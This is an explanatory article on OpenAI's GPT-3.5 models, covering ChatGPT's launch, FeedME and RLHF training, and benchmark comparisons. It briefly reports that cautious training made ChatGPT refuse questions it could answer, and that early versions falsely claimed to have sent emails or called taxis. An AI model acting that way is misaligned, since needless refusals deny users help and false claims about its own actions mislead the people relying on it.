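# GPT-3.5: OpenAI's language models from code-davinci-002 to the first ChatGPT

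## The models and the launch of ChatGPT

GPT-3.5 was a family of five language models that OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco, released between March 2022 and March 2023. It followed GPT-3, released in 2020, and preceded GPT-4, released in March 2023. Most users encountered only the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The other four were products for programmers.

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. During training, an algorithm runs the model on an enormous amount of text from the web, including computer code, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training maximises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text, where xₜ is the token at position t. To write,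 the model draws a token according to the probabilities it assigns, adds it to the text and repeats.

A model with only this training is a base model. In May 2024, John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that base models do autocomplete. A base model given a question may well produce more questions, so users had to write elaborate prompts with worked examples to get an answer.

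Fine-tuning is further training, on much less data, that changes what kind of text the model tends to produce. The most important kind here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and a second model learns to predict those preferences as a score. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly.

OpenAI sold access to most of these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to a model and get text back. Customers pay by the token.

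| Model | Release | Built on | Training | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | March 2022 | (base model) | next-token prediction | – |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | supervised fine-tuning | – |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF | $20 per million tokens |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022 | RLHF on dialogue | free |
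| gpt-3.5-turbo | 1 March 2023 | the ChatGPT model | RLHF on dialogue | $2 per million tokens |

OpenAI announced text-davinci-003 on a Monday in late November 2022, as VentureBeat (2022) reported, and released ChatGPT that Wednesday. Three months later, it offered developers the chat model as gpt-3.5-turbo, at a tenth of text-davinci-003's price.

### The decision to launch

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering system from December 2021 that searched the web and wrote answers from what it found. Schulman, who had worked on WebGPT, told Patel that question answering "really wants to be in a chat" because people ask follow-up questions, and sometimes the right reply to a vague question is another question. So the team decided to make the next version conversational and built it on GPT-3.5. Google had already described two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman considered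 them mostly for fun, good at playing a persona but not much use to someone who needed code reworked. His team's assistant could also browse the web, but they played that feature down once they saw how much the model could answer without it.

Chat also made the training data easier to collect. OpenAI's main fine-tuning effort at the time produced models that followed single instructions, and its labellers had to decide what counted as a helpful completion of a text. Schulman called that a poorly defined task. But people already had an intuition about what a helpful robot should say in a conversation.

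GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Its first fine-tuned versions sometimes gave amazing answers and sometimes unhinged ones, so OpenAI did not consider them ready for release. But they were exciting enough that, by Schulman's account, people forgot about chat for a while.

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, said on Lenny's Podcast in August 2025 that OpenAI had decided around this time to make something for consumers because the API was a poor way to learn. Every change to a model broke customers' applications, which made it hard to experiment, and feedback from end users reached OpenAI only through developers. A group of volunteers held a hackathon on GPT-4 and built prototypes, including a bot that joined meetings and a coding tool, but testers kept wanting to use each tool for something else. After a couple of months, the volunteers decided to ship something open-ended to find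 out what people would do with it.

Forbes gave a less flattering account of this episode in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It reported that chief executive Sam Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of specialised products, then reversed course in November when those products failed to catch on inside the company. The two accounts are compatible, and both suggest that OpenAI chose the general chatbot partly because the narrower ideas had failed.

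Meanwhile, friends and family of the staff had been trying the chatbot, though accounts differ on how many. Schulman told Manke, of UC Berkeley, in a 2023 interview that there were 30 or 40, and that they "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it." The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) puts the group at about 50. Turley emailed each of them every day, and Liam Fedus, a researcher on the team, recalled that about a tenth used the chatbot daily. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman recalled about 200 testers, whom OpenAI had to pay, but he may have meant a different group. The accounts agree that the reception was lukewarm, although Christina Kim, another researcher, told The Verge that two startup founders used it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

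OpenAI had good reasons to wait. It had a stronger model that it hadn't released, the team knew of no successful general chatbot, and that same month Meta had taken down the public demo of its language model Galactica after it generated false research. But Schulman and Altman both wanted people to be able to use the technology early, and The Verge cites a New York Times report that some staff feared a competitor would launch first. Fedus and Kim credit Schulman with the deciding vote, about two weeks before the end of November.

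Brockman told Stratechery that he saw the launch as a way to test the serving infrastructure before the release of GPT-4, which he expected to attract more users. In a November 2023 post reported by Business Insider, he similarly wrote that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4.

OpenAI did not treat the release as a new kind of risk. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, explained that GPT-3.5 models were already in public use and produced the same unwanted outputs that testing found in ChatGPT. Staff and outside groups still spent time trying to break the chatbot. Schulman said in the same interviews that the standard for release was for ChatGPT to be more factual and safer than the models already available, and that "limited evaluations"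 showed it was slightly better.

Turley gave the project ten days. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and left out some features, including a record of past conversations, which became the first thing users asked for. Turley and Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, described the days before launch on the company's podcast in July 2025 (OpenAI (2025)). The team planned to call the product "Chat with GPT-3.5" and shortened the name roughly a day before launch. The night before launch, staff were still debating whether to go ahead, and Chen recalled that chief scientist Ilya Sutskever put ten hard questions to the model and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable.

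They went ahead with what they called a "low-key research preview". According to the launch post, OpenAI (2022), the purpose was to get users' feedback and learn the system's strengths and weaknesses. The post warned of plausible-sounding wrong answers and excessive wordiness, and announced a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. Turley planned to collect the data over the holidays and then wind the preview down.

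### What staff expected and what happened

Nobody involved seems to have forecast the response. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2023) that staff had bet on the number of users in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. The Verge describes an internal Slack poll in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000, and colleagues called one guess of a million wildly optimistic. The two reports disagree about the highest guess. Brockman announced a million users within five days, so the typical guess was too low by a factor of twenty or more.

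Turley recalled on OpenAI's podcast that on the first day he suspected the dashboard was broken, on the second he attributed the numbers to Japanese Reddit users, and on the third he thought the chatbot was going viral but would fade. By the fourth he had changed his mind. Altman was still telling the staff Christmas party that interest would die down. Practically everything ran short, from processors to database connections, and Brockman remembered the login system as a big bottleneck. The chatbot's faults were also visible from the start. VentureBeat reported on launch day that a user had got it to write a story, in a nonfiction style, about the health benefits of eating crushed glass.

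The figure usually quoted for the next stage is 100 million users within two months, which Thompson (2022) repeats in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*. It is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, not a count by OpenAI. They used visitor data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb to estimate how many people were active during January 2023, and Reuters reported the result at the start of February. The Verge gives a much lower number for the same point, "more than 30 million users". The two figures are hard to reconcile, because ChatGPT required an account at the time and active users could not outnumber registered ones. One possible reason for the gap is that traffic data include everyone who loads a page, even people who got no further than the notice that ChatGPT was at capacity. The 100 million is best treated as an outside estimate that may be far off. The growth was clearly real and lasting, as Thompson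 gives 1.6 billion visits for March 2023 alone.

### Better model or easier access?

When ChatGPT launched, API customers had been able to use GPT-3.5 models for more than eight months without anything like this happening. Heaven asked the people who built ChatGPT what had changed. "We don't know," said Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, which works on making models do what their users want. But he and his colleagues did offer evidence for two explanations.

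One explanation for ChatGPT's success is access. Leike said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year, a slight overstatement since they were released in March. Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference between the models, but that ChatGPT was more usable. Andrew Mayne, the host of OpenAI's podcast, who had sat in on a planning meeting, recalled similar reasoning: the models scored equally, but ChatGPT's interface spared people most of the prompting. ChatGPT was also free, and Rachitsky, in *Inside ChatGPT*, lists the lack of a waiting list among the accidental decisions that mattered.

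The other explanation is that the model had improved in ways benchmarks did not measure. Fedus told Heaven that the team had added some conversational data to the training, which "had a big positive impact". Schulman thought the chat model was better at working out what a user meant, and he told Manke that it was "maybe slightly above threshold" in making less up. He told Patel that some faults took little data to fix. Early versions, for example, would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. About 30 training examples explaining what the model could not do were enough to correct this, and the correction carried over to abilities the examples did not cover.

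OpenAI's launch post has a similar side-by-side comparison. The prompt asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. The reply from InstructGPT, the company's earlier instruction-following model, described Columbus as very excited to be here. ChatGPT's reply noted that Columbus died in 1506, then answered as if the visit had happened. OpenAI picked the example, so it shows the kind of difference the team wanted but is little evidence of how often users would have noticed one.

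The best available test of the two explanations is text-davinci-003, which had RLHF training and came out two days before ChatGPT, but without a free chat page. Schulman told Patel that a chat wrapper around an RL-trained instruction model released shortly before ChatGPT, which from the timing must be text-davinci-003, would have come "decently close". He said that model wrote better poetry than ChatGPT but was worse on facts and at knowing its own limits. His view is fairly strong evidence for the access explanation, because he had the most reason to credit the model. But access did not guarantee success, since Galactica was also open to the public and Meta withdrew it within days because of its fabrications.

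Neither explanation accounts well for the reaction of the friends and family who tested ChatGPT. They had the chat interface and something close to the final model, but were only mildly pleased. They did not have a large group of other users to learn from. Schulman suggested to Manke that people had shown each other how to use ChatGPT and picked up ideas from seeing what others did with it, and his own feed filled with screenshots in the days after release. Forty testers cannot produce that effect, and neither can an API that only programmers use, but a free page with no queue can if the answers are good enough to share. People who had guessed wrong beforehand pieced this explanation together after the fact, but it accounts for more of the record than either of the other two alone.

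In 2024, Patel asked Schulman whether somebody else could have built ChatGPT first. Schulman thought an outside team could have come fairly close if OpenAI had offered GPT-3.5 for fine-tuning, though he could not remember whether it had. The team would have needed several rounds of people correcting the model's own output, because a model has trouble fitting text written purely by humans, however good the text is. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a December 2025 interview, reports him saying that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. He pointed to nanoGPT, a small program for training GPT models, written by one person, that runs on a single machine. TeamDay's headline is that ChatGPT could have been built in 2018, but in the quoted words Schulman was talking about the model's level and supposing a team that already knew which methods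 would work.

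## How each model was trained

OpenAI made the GPT-3.5 models in stages. The main record of which method produced which model is its "Model index for researchers", a web page the company has since removed. Copies survive, including an English extract on scuttle.klotz.me and a Chinese translation of most of the page on cfanz.cn.

### The base model: code-davinci-002

According to the index, OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 series on a mixture of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, with code-davinci-002 as the base model. The code came from earlier work on Codex, a line of models descended from GPT-3 that OpenAI introduced in 2021 to write and complete programs. Microsoft's *Codex models and Azure OpenAI Service* describes the Codex models as trained on natural language and billions of lines of code, and as strongest in Python. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability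 Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, describe code-davinci-002 as the most capable Codex model and the base of GPT-3.5, so ChatGPT was built on a model that OpenAI offered to programmers for completing code.

OpenAI also used GPT-3.5's training run to test a new training system. In *GPT-4*, its March 2023 post announcing that model, OpenAI wrote that it had spent two years rebuilding the system and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's Azure, and that it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a first "test run". OpenAI fixed some bugs that the run exposed, and GPT-4's training then went smoothly enough for the company to predict its performance in advance.

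This first stage, called pretraining, accounts for nearly all the computation. The best figures come from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Pretraining the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while training the RLHF version took 60. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Pretraining also seems to supply most of the ability. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's capabilities came primarily from this stage and that RLHF did not improve its exam results.

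But a base model only continues the text it is given. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more requests for stories, none of them about a frog. This was a reasonable continuation, because web pages that contain one writing prompt often contain several. To get a simple summary, a user might paste in a passage, write that a second-grader had asked what it meant, and end with "I rephrased it for him:" so that the natural continuation would be a summary.

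### FeedME: text-davinci-002

OpenAI turned code-davinci-002 into text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model-written answers that labellers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality, according to the index's definition as quoted in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023).

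Supervised fine-tuning usually maximises the sum of log π(y | x) over the chosen examples, where x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. This is still next-token prediction, but in the new training text a good answer always follows the prompt.

OpenAI took the best answers from all of its models, according to the index. A participant in the discussion under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked Jan Leike which models these were. Leike answered that they were a mix of previously trained models, with very few samples from base models, if any.

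FeedME uses human ratings, as RLHF does, but discards most of the information in them. If labellers rate three answers to the same prompt 7, 6 and 1, FeedME trains on the answer rated 7 and drops the other two. The training doesn't reflect that the 6 was nearly right and the 1 was terrible. The model becomes less likely to write the bad answer only because it becomes more likely to write something else. In RLHF, the model that scores answers (the reward model) learns from both good and bad ones, so its scores can push the language model away from the bad ones.

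FeedME trains on a fixed collection of text, whereas in RLHF the model writes new answers throughout training and learns from the scores they get. A model trained with RLHF can therefore end up producing things, good or bad, that nobody demonstrated.

OpenAI did not explain why it chose FeedME for this model, but the method has some fairly clear advantages. The labelling interface for InstructGPT already asked for a rating from 1 to 7 on every answer, so OpenAI already had the data. FeedME also needs no reward model, which would have to be trained and which the language model could exploit. Ouyang and colleagues listed a similar method, imitating a subset of the comparison data, among the simpler alternatives worth trying. Using model-written answers may also help because, according to John Schulman, models have trouble fitting text written purely by humans.

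A model trained this way can only imitate the best existing answers, including their bad habits. Contributors to the LessWrong discussion pointed out that if RLHF models wrote many of the top-rated answers, text-davinci-002 could have copied their quirks without going through RLHF itself. Outsiders mistook it for an RLHF model for months.

### Reinforcement learning: text-davinci-003

The index lists text-davinci-003 as trained by reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), using reward models trained on human comparisons. It describes the training of OpenAI's PPO models as similar to that in the InstructGPT paper, but possibly on different data, because OpenAI generally used the best datasets it had at the time.

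The only link between the published recipe and text-davinci-003 is the word "similarly". Ouyang and colleagues worked with GPT-3 models, and every number below comes from those models. Although none of the numbers were measured on text-davinci-003, they are the best available guide to how OpenAI trained it.

The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that checked, among other things, whether candidates agreed with the researchers about sensitive content. Most prompts for the later stages came from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's Playground web page, where OpenAI notified them that it might use their data for training. More than 96% of the data was in English.

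| Stage | Training prompts | What labellers provided |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | about 13,000 | a written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | a ranking of 4 to 9 model answers per prompt |
| PPO | about 31,000 | nothing |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the model a reasonable starting point. The researchers noticed that after one pass through the data, the model was already getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, yet people's ratings of its answers kept improving with more passes. How well a model predicts a particular person's words is evidently a poor measure of whether people will like its answers.

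#### The reward model

The reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. If a labeller preferred answer a to answer b, the loss on that pair is

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The term σ(…) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeller would prefer a. Training lowers the loss by raising the score of the preferred answer relative to the other. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team averaged the loss over all the pairs for a prompt.

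Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 2 and the other answer a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the estimated probability is σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training would make a larger correction. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, because the loss depends only on the difference. The team therefore shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

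The team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every size of language model, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable and using one would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. The smaller model predicted the preferences of the labellers it had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of other labellers about 70% of the time. The labellers themselves agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

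#### PPO and the drift penalty

In the last stage, the reward model scores the language model's answers, while another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. PPO raises the probability of the tokens in answers that score above the estimate and lowers it for those in answers that score below. It limits each update by removing any further gain once a token's probability has moved about 20% in the rewarded direction. The model wrote 256,000 answers during this stage, roughly eight per prompt, and no person read them.

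The full objective, which training maximises, is

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ].

Here E means an average, π is the model in training, π_SFT is the supervised model it started from, and z is a piece of ordinary pretraining text. In the paper, β is 0.02 and γ is 27.8.

The β term penalizes the model for drifting away from the supervised model. The reward model only approximates what people like, and it is least reliable on answers unlike the ones people ranked, so without a penalty PPO tends to lead the model to strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

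To continue the made-up example, suppose the answer with a reward of 2 is 100 tokens long, and training has made each token 1.22 times as likely as under the supervised model. The logarithm of 1.22 is about 0.2, so the log ratio for the whole answer is 100 × 0.2 = 20. The penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which leaves a net reward of 1.6. That is still higher than the other answer's net reward if that answer has a reward of 1 and its likelihood has not changed. But if each token had become 1.65 times as likely, the penalty would be about 1.0 and the two net rewards would be about equal. The model can therefore move far from its starting point, as long as the reward model scores the result highly enough to outweigh the penalty.

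### What the InstructGPT experiments found

Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to those of the largest GPT-3. The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had not used for training. Labellers who had no part in the training had similar preferences.

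Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model is more useful for judging what reinforcement learning added. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time. That is a large gain over imitating human answers, but the comparison did not include FeedME, which also imitates good model answers.

InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it added invented content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The InstructGPT paper's introduction says the model gave truthful and informative answers to them about twice as often as GPT-3, while the results section calls the improvement small but significant.

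InstructGPT improved less on harmful content. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but did no better without that request and was much more toxic when asked to be, which makes sense for a model trained to follow instructions. During training, the team told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

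Some of InstructGPT's faults plausibly came from its training. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed some possibilities. The researchers suspected that it hedged like this because they had instructed labellers to reward humility about what one knows. The model also accepted false premises in questions, such as why it is important to eat socks after meditating, probably because few training prompts contained false premises.

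#### The alignment tax

The first PPO models had become worse than GPT-3 at several standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. The paper uses the term "alignment tax" for performance lost on other tasks when a model is trained to behave as people want. It warns that a high tax could give people a reason to prefer models without such training.

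The team's remedy was the γ term in the objective, which also trained the model at each update to predict ordinary pretraining text, so that it would keep what it had learned from that text. They used eight times as many pretraining examples as answers written during PPO. This made the drops in score smaller on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with hardly any effect on labellers' preferences. But the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, the second version of SQuAD and translation. A stronger drift penalty worked less well because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading-comprehension scores.

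OpenAI did not say whether it used the pretraining term for text-davinci-003, so the reduction in the alignment tax that the paper reported may not apply to that model.

### Dialogue: ChatGPT and gpt-3.5-turbo

ChatGPT's training followed the same sequence with different data. According to OpenAI's launch post, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they could consult a model's suggestions while writing the replies. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT dataset into dialogue, mixed it with these conversations, and used the combined data for supervised fine-tuning.

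To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI had trainers talk to the chatbot. It then picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. The trainers were therefore judging replies in the middle of a conversation, where a good answer depends on what came before. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model with PPO and repeated the process several times. Repetition helps because each round changes the kind of answers the model writes, and new rankings keep the reward model accurate on those answers.

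The conversations had to teach the model some behaviors that single instructions did not. In the interviews with Heaven, the team listed asking follow-up questions when a request was unclear, telling users they were talking to an AI, and refusing tasks the model was not supposed to do. The stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" emerged during this training, although nobody had explicitly put it in.

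OpenAI sold the ChatGPT model to developers as gpt-3.5-turbo and did not separately describe how it was trained. The index describes the first snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, as an improvement on text-davinci-003 "optimized for chat". OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 1 September 2021, which is consistent with the index's date for the series' training data.

#### Faults that OpenAI traced to training

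In the launch post, OpenAI said one reason ChatGPT gave wrong answers that sounded right was that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The reward model predicts which answer a trainer would prefer, and a trainer who misses an error may prefer the answer that contains it.

Supervised training also caused a problem because the ideal answer depends on what the model learned in pretraining, while the trainer writing the demonstration can only rely on their own knowledge. A trainer who correctly names the architect of an obscure building cannot tell whether the model has learned that fact. If it has, the example teaches it to use the fact, but otherwise the example teaches it to produce a specific name anyway.

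OpenAI found that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The model could also respond that it didn't know something, then answer correctly when the question was slightly rephrased, so a refusal was poor evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

OpenAI later reported a related effect in GPT-4. The base model was well calibrated, meaning its confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, but later training made it less so. OpenAI described GPT-4's RLHF as the same process it had used with GPT-3.5, so ChatGPT may well have had the same problem.

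OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness on its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and on over-optimisation, which the drift penalty is meant to limit. If trainers usually rank longer answers higher, a reward model can learn to score length itself, and PPO will then train ChatGPT to add words even when they aren't useful.

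## What each training step changed

Each GPT-3.5 model differs from its predecessor mainly by one training step, so comparing consecutive models gives a rough idea of what each step did. The widest set of scores comes from Ye and colleagues at Fudan University, who tested six models: GPT-3 (davinci in the API), text-davinci-001 (GPT-3 with FeedME training), code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. Their 21 datasets covered nine language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, judging the sentiment of a review and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the tasks zero-shot (with no worked examples in the prompt) and few-shot (with one or three).

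One task was to label each word in a newspaper sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. It shows the effects of the steps unusually clearly:

| Model | What was new | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | – | 0% | 47% |
| code-davinci-002 | a base model trained on text and code | 47% | 86% |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 71% | 79% |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 75% | 84% |
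| gpt-3.5-turbo | RLHF on dialogue | no usable answers | 77% |

With examples in the prompt, the new base model accounts for all of the improvement, and fine-tuning lowered scores by a few points. Fine-tuning helped a lot when the prompt had no examples, because the model could then infer what the user wanted without them. The chat model failed without examples because its answers were not in the required format.

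### The new base model and the argument over code

Ye and colleagues tested both GPT-3 and code-davinci-002 on 100 samples per dataset, so at least these two models' scores are comparable. The gain varied widely between tasks. On three datasets that test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, GPT-3 scored 34% or 35% with three examples, about the same as guessing, while code-davinci-002 scored between 68% and 75%. But GPT-3 already scored 96% and 99% at judging reviewers' opinions of particular features of laptops and restaurants, which left almost no room for improvement.

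In December 2022, Fu, Peng and Khot of the Allen Institute for AI published a blog post that tried to trace each of ChatGPT's abilities to a training step. A 2023 repost, *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?*, contains the full argument. The post's best-known claim is that training on code probably produced the models' chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

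The argument is by elimination. The original GPT-3 had no training on code and could not reason this way. Its instruction-tuned version, text-davinci-001, was also poor at it, so learning to follow instructions was probably not the cause. The models that could do it had all been trained on a lot of code. They were code-davinci-002 and its descendants, Google's PaLM, and the model behind the programming assistant Copilot. The post suggests that code might help because a program breaks a problem into steps, and because predicting code often depends on something much earlier in the file, such as an unclosed bracket or a function defined hundreds of lines before.

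This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weak. The post originally said that text-davinci-001 couldn't do chain-of-thought reasoning at all. After a correction from Denny Zhou of Google Brain, it said that the model could, but much less well. The difference between the models was therefore one of degree. Fu and colleagues called code the "number one suspect" and acknowledged that they had only correlations. Interconnects' *Code*, a newsletter article on code in language models, called the evidence circumstantial.

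The larger problem is that more than code changed. The same post argues that code-davinci-002 was very likely not built on the original GPT-3. Its training data ran to 2021 instead of 2019, and it could read a much longer prompt, an ability that is hard to add to a finished model of GPT-3's design. OpenAI had also rebuilt its training system. If the base model was new, then newer text, more computation or better training methods could each explain part of the improvement, and the public scores can't separate their effects from the effect of code.

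To separate them, researchers have to train models themselves and vary the code in the training data. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code with text-only models of 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. The model with code did better on most reasoning tasks, including many unrelated to programming. But the researchers added the code to the same amount of text, so the model with code also had more training data.

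Any experiment that adds code to the training data must either remove text or increase the total amount of data. If it removes text, a worse score might come from the missing text. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) therefore tested both approaches, using a range of code proportions instead of only comparing some code with none.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, called the link between code and reasoning "popular yet unverified" and tested it for mathematical reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a model trained on mathematics alone scored 20.5%. Training on code first and then mathematics raised the score slightly, to 21.9%, but mixing the two in one stage lowered it to 17.6%. Code training helped more when the model could write and run Python to solve the problems. In that setting, the model trained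 on code first scored 17.4%, compared with 11.4% for the one trained on mathematics alone.

By 2025, researchers had largely moved from asking whether code can help to asking why it does. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), for example, built matching sets of training examples in ordinary language and ten programming languages to study which properties of code matter. Together, these studies make it likely that code contributed to GPT-3.5's reasoning, but they can't show how much of the gap between GPT-3 and code-davinci-002 it explains.

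### FeedME and the effect of the prompt

In May 2022, shortly after the release of text-davinci-002, Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding one sentence to the prompt could greatly improve the model's answers. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then gave the question and reasoning back to the model, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get a final answer.

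| Test | Asked directly | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems with several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The sentence helped on problems that needed several steps, because a model that writes down an intermediate result can use it to predict what comes next instead of having to produce the answer at once. Questions about everyday knowledge required little working out, and the score on them fell slightly. Eight examples that gave only the answers raised the MultiArith score to just 33.8%, while eight that included the reasoning raised it to 93.0%.

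FeedME doesn't seem to be the source of this ability, since PaLM, which had no comparable fine-tuning, went from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith with the same sentence. The experiment does show that a single prompt can badly understate what a model can do. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, text-davinci-002 went from 12.7% to 54.3% when Kojima and colleagues changed only the phrase that asked for the final answer, with no reasoning involved. Guessing gets about half of such questions right, so the lower score mostly measured whether the model answered in the expected form.

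In the Fudan tests, code-davinci-002 did better than text-davinci-002, which was fine-tuned from it, on about three-quarters of the datasets when the prompt contained three examples. Without examples the two were about even, with code-davinci-002 ahead on 11 of 21. Ye and colleagues attributed text-davinci-002's losses to the alignment tax that OpenAI had described in its InstructGPT paper. Fu and colleagues had taken a similar view in December, that fine-tuning made the model better at following instructions without examples but worse at learning from examples.

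On the laptop reviews, for example, code-davinci-002 scored 97.0% with three examples, against 85.4% for text-davinci-002. But because OpenAI limited how fast they could send requests, the researchers used different numbers of samples for different models:

- 100 per dataset for GPT-3 and code-davinci-002
- up to 1,000 for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002
- the full dataset for text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo.

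They wrote that testing some models on only 100 samples did not affect the overall trend, but that may be too optimistic. A score of 75% on 100 samples can easily be off by eight points, and most of the base model's leads over text-davinci-002 were smaller than that. The laptop gap is 11.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.6, which is too large to be due to chance in a random sample. GPT-3 scored 96% on the laptop reviews, far above every fine-tuned model. But the only two models tested on 100 samples are also the only two base models, so the published scores are consistent with either base models being better at this task or those 100 reviews being easier than the other 231.

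The reading-comprehension results also seem to contain an error. The researchers scored answers by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. On one dataset, SQuAD 1.1, the three-example exact-match scores for code-davinci-002 are identical to its F1 scores, to two decimal places, in all ten columns. Somebody almost certainly copied the wrong row. The paper's statement that the base model led its successors by ten to twenty points on reading comprehension seems to rest partly on that row. By F1, text-davinci-003 scored higher than code-davinci-002 on SQuAD 1.1, at about 90% against 87%.

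FeedME probably reduced text-davinci-002's ability to learn from examples, since the pattern recurs across many tasks, but the size of the loss is very uncertain.

### What RLHF did to scores

Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes a model's answers more like a person's without directly improving its performance. They reported that text-davinci-003 performed about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks, but worse at classifying sentiment and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

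Their zero-shot results look better for RLHF. The RLHF model scored higher than text-davinci-002 on 14 of the 21 datasets. On the three datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 46% to 64%, from 43% to 64% and from 38% to 69%. The worst loss was on SQuAD 1.1, where the score fell from 89% to 78%. With three examples in the prompt, the RLHF model did better on that dataset too, so the fall may have been due more to how it phrased its answers than to how well it understood the passage. With examples, it led on most datasets, though often by very little.

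The scores suggest that RLHF helped text-davinci-003 with unfamiliar instructions but did little for tasks where examples already made the instruction clear. The comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed the training data as well as the method.

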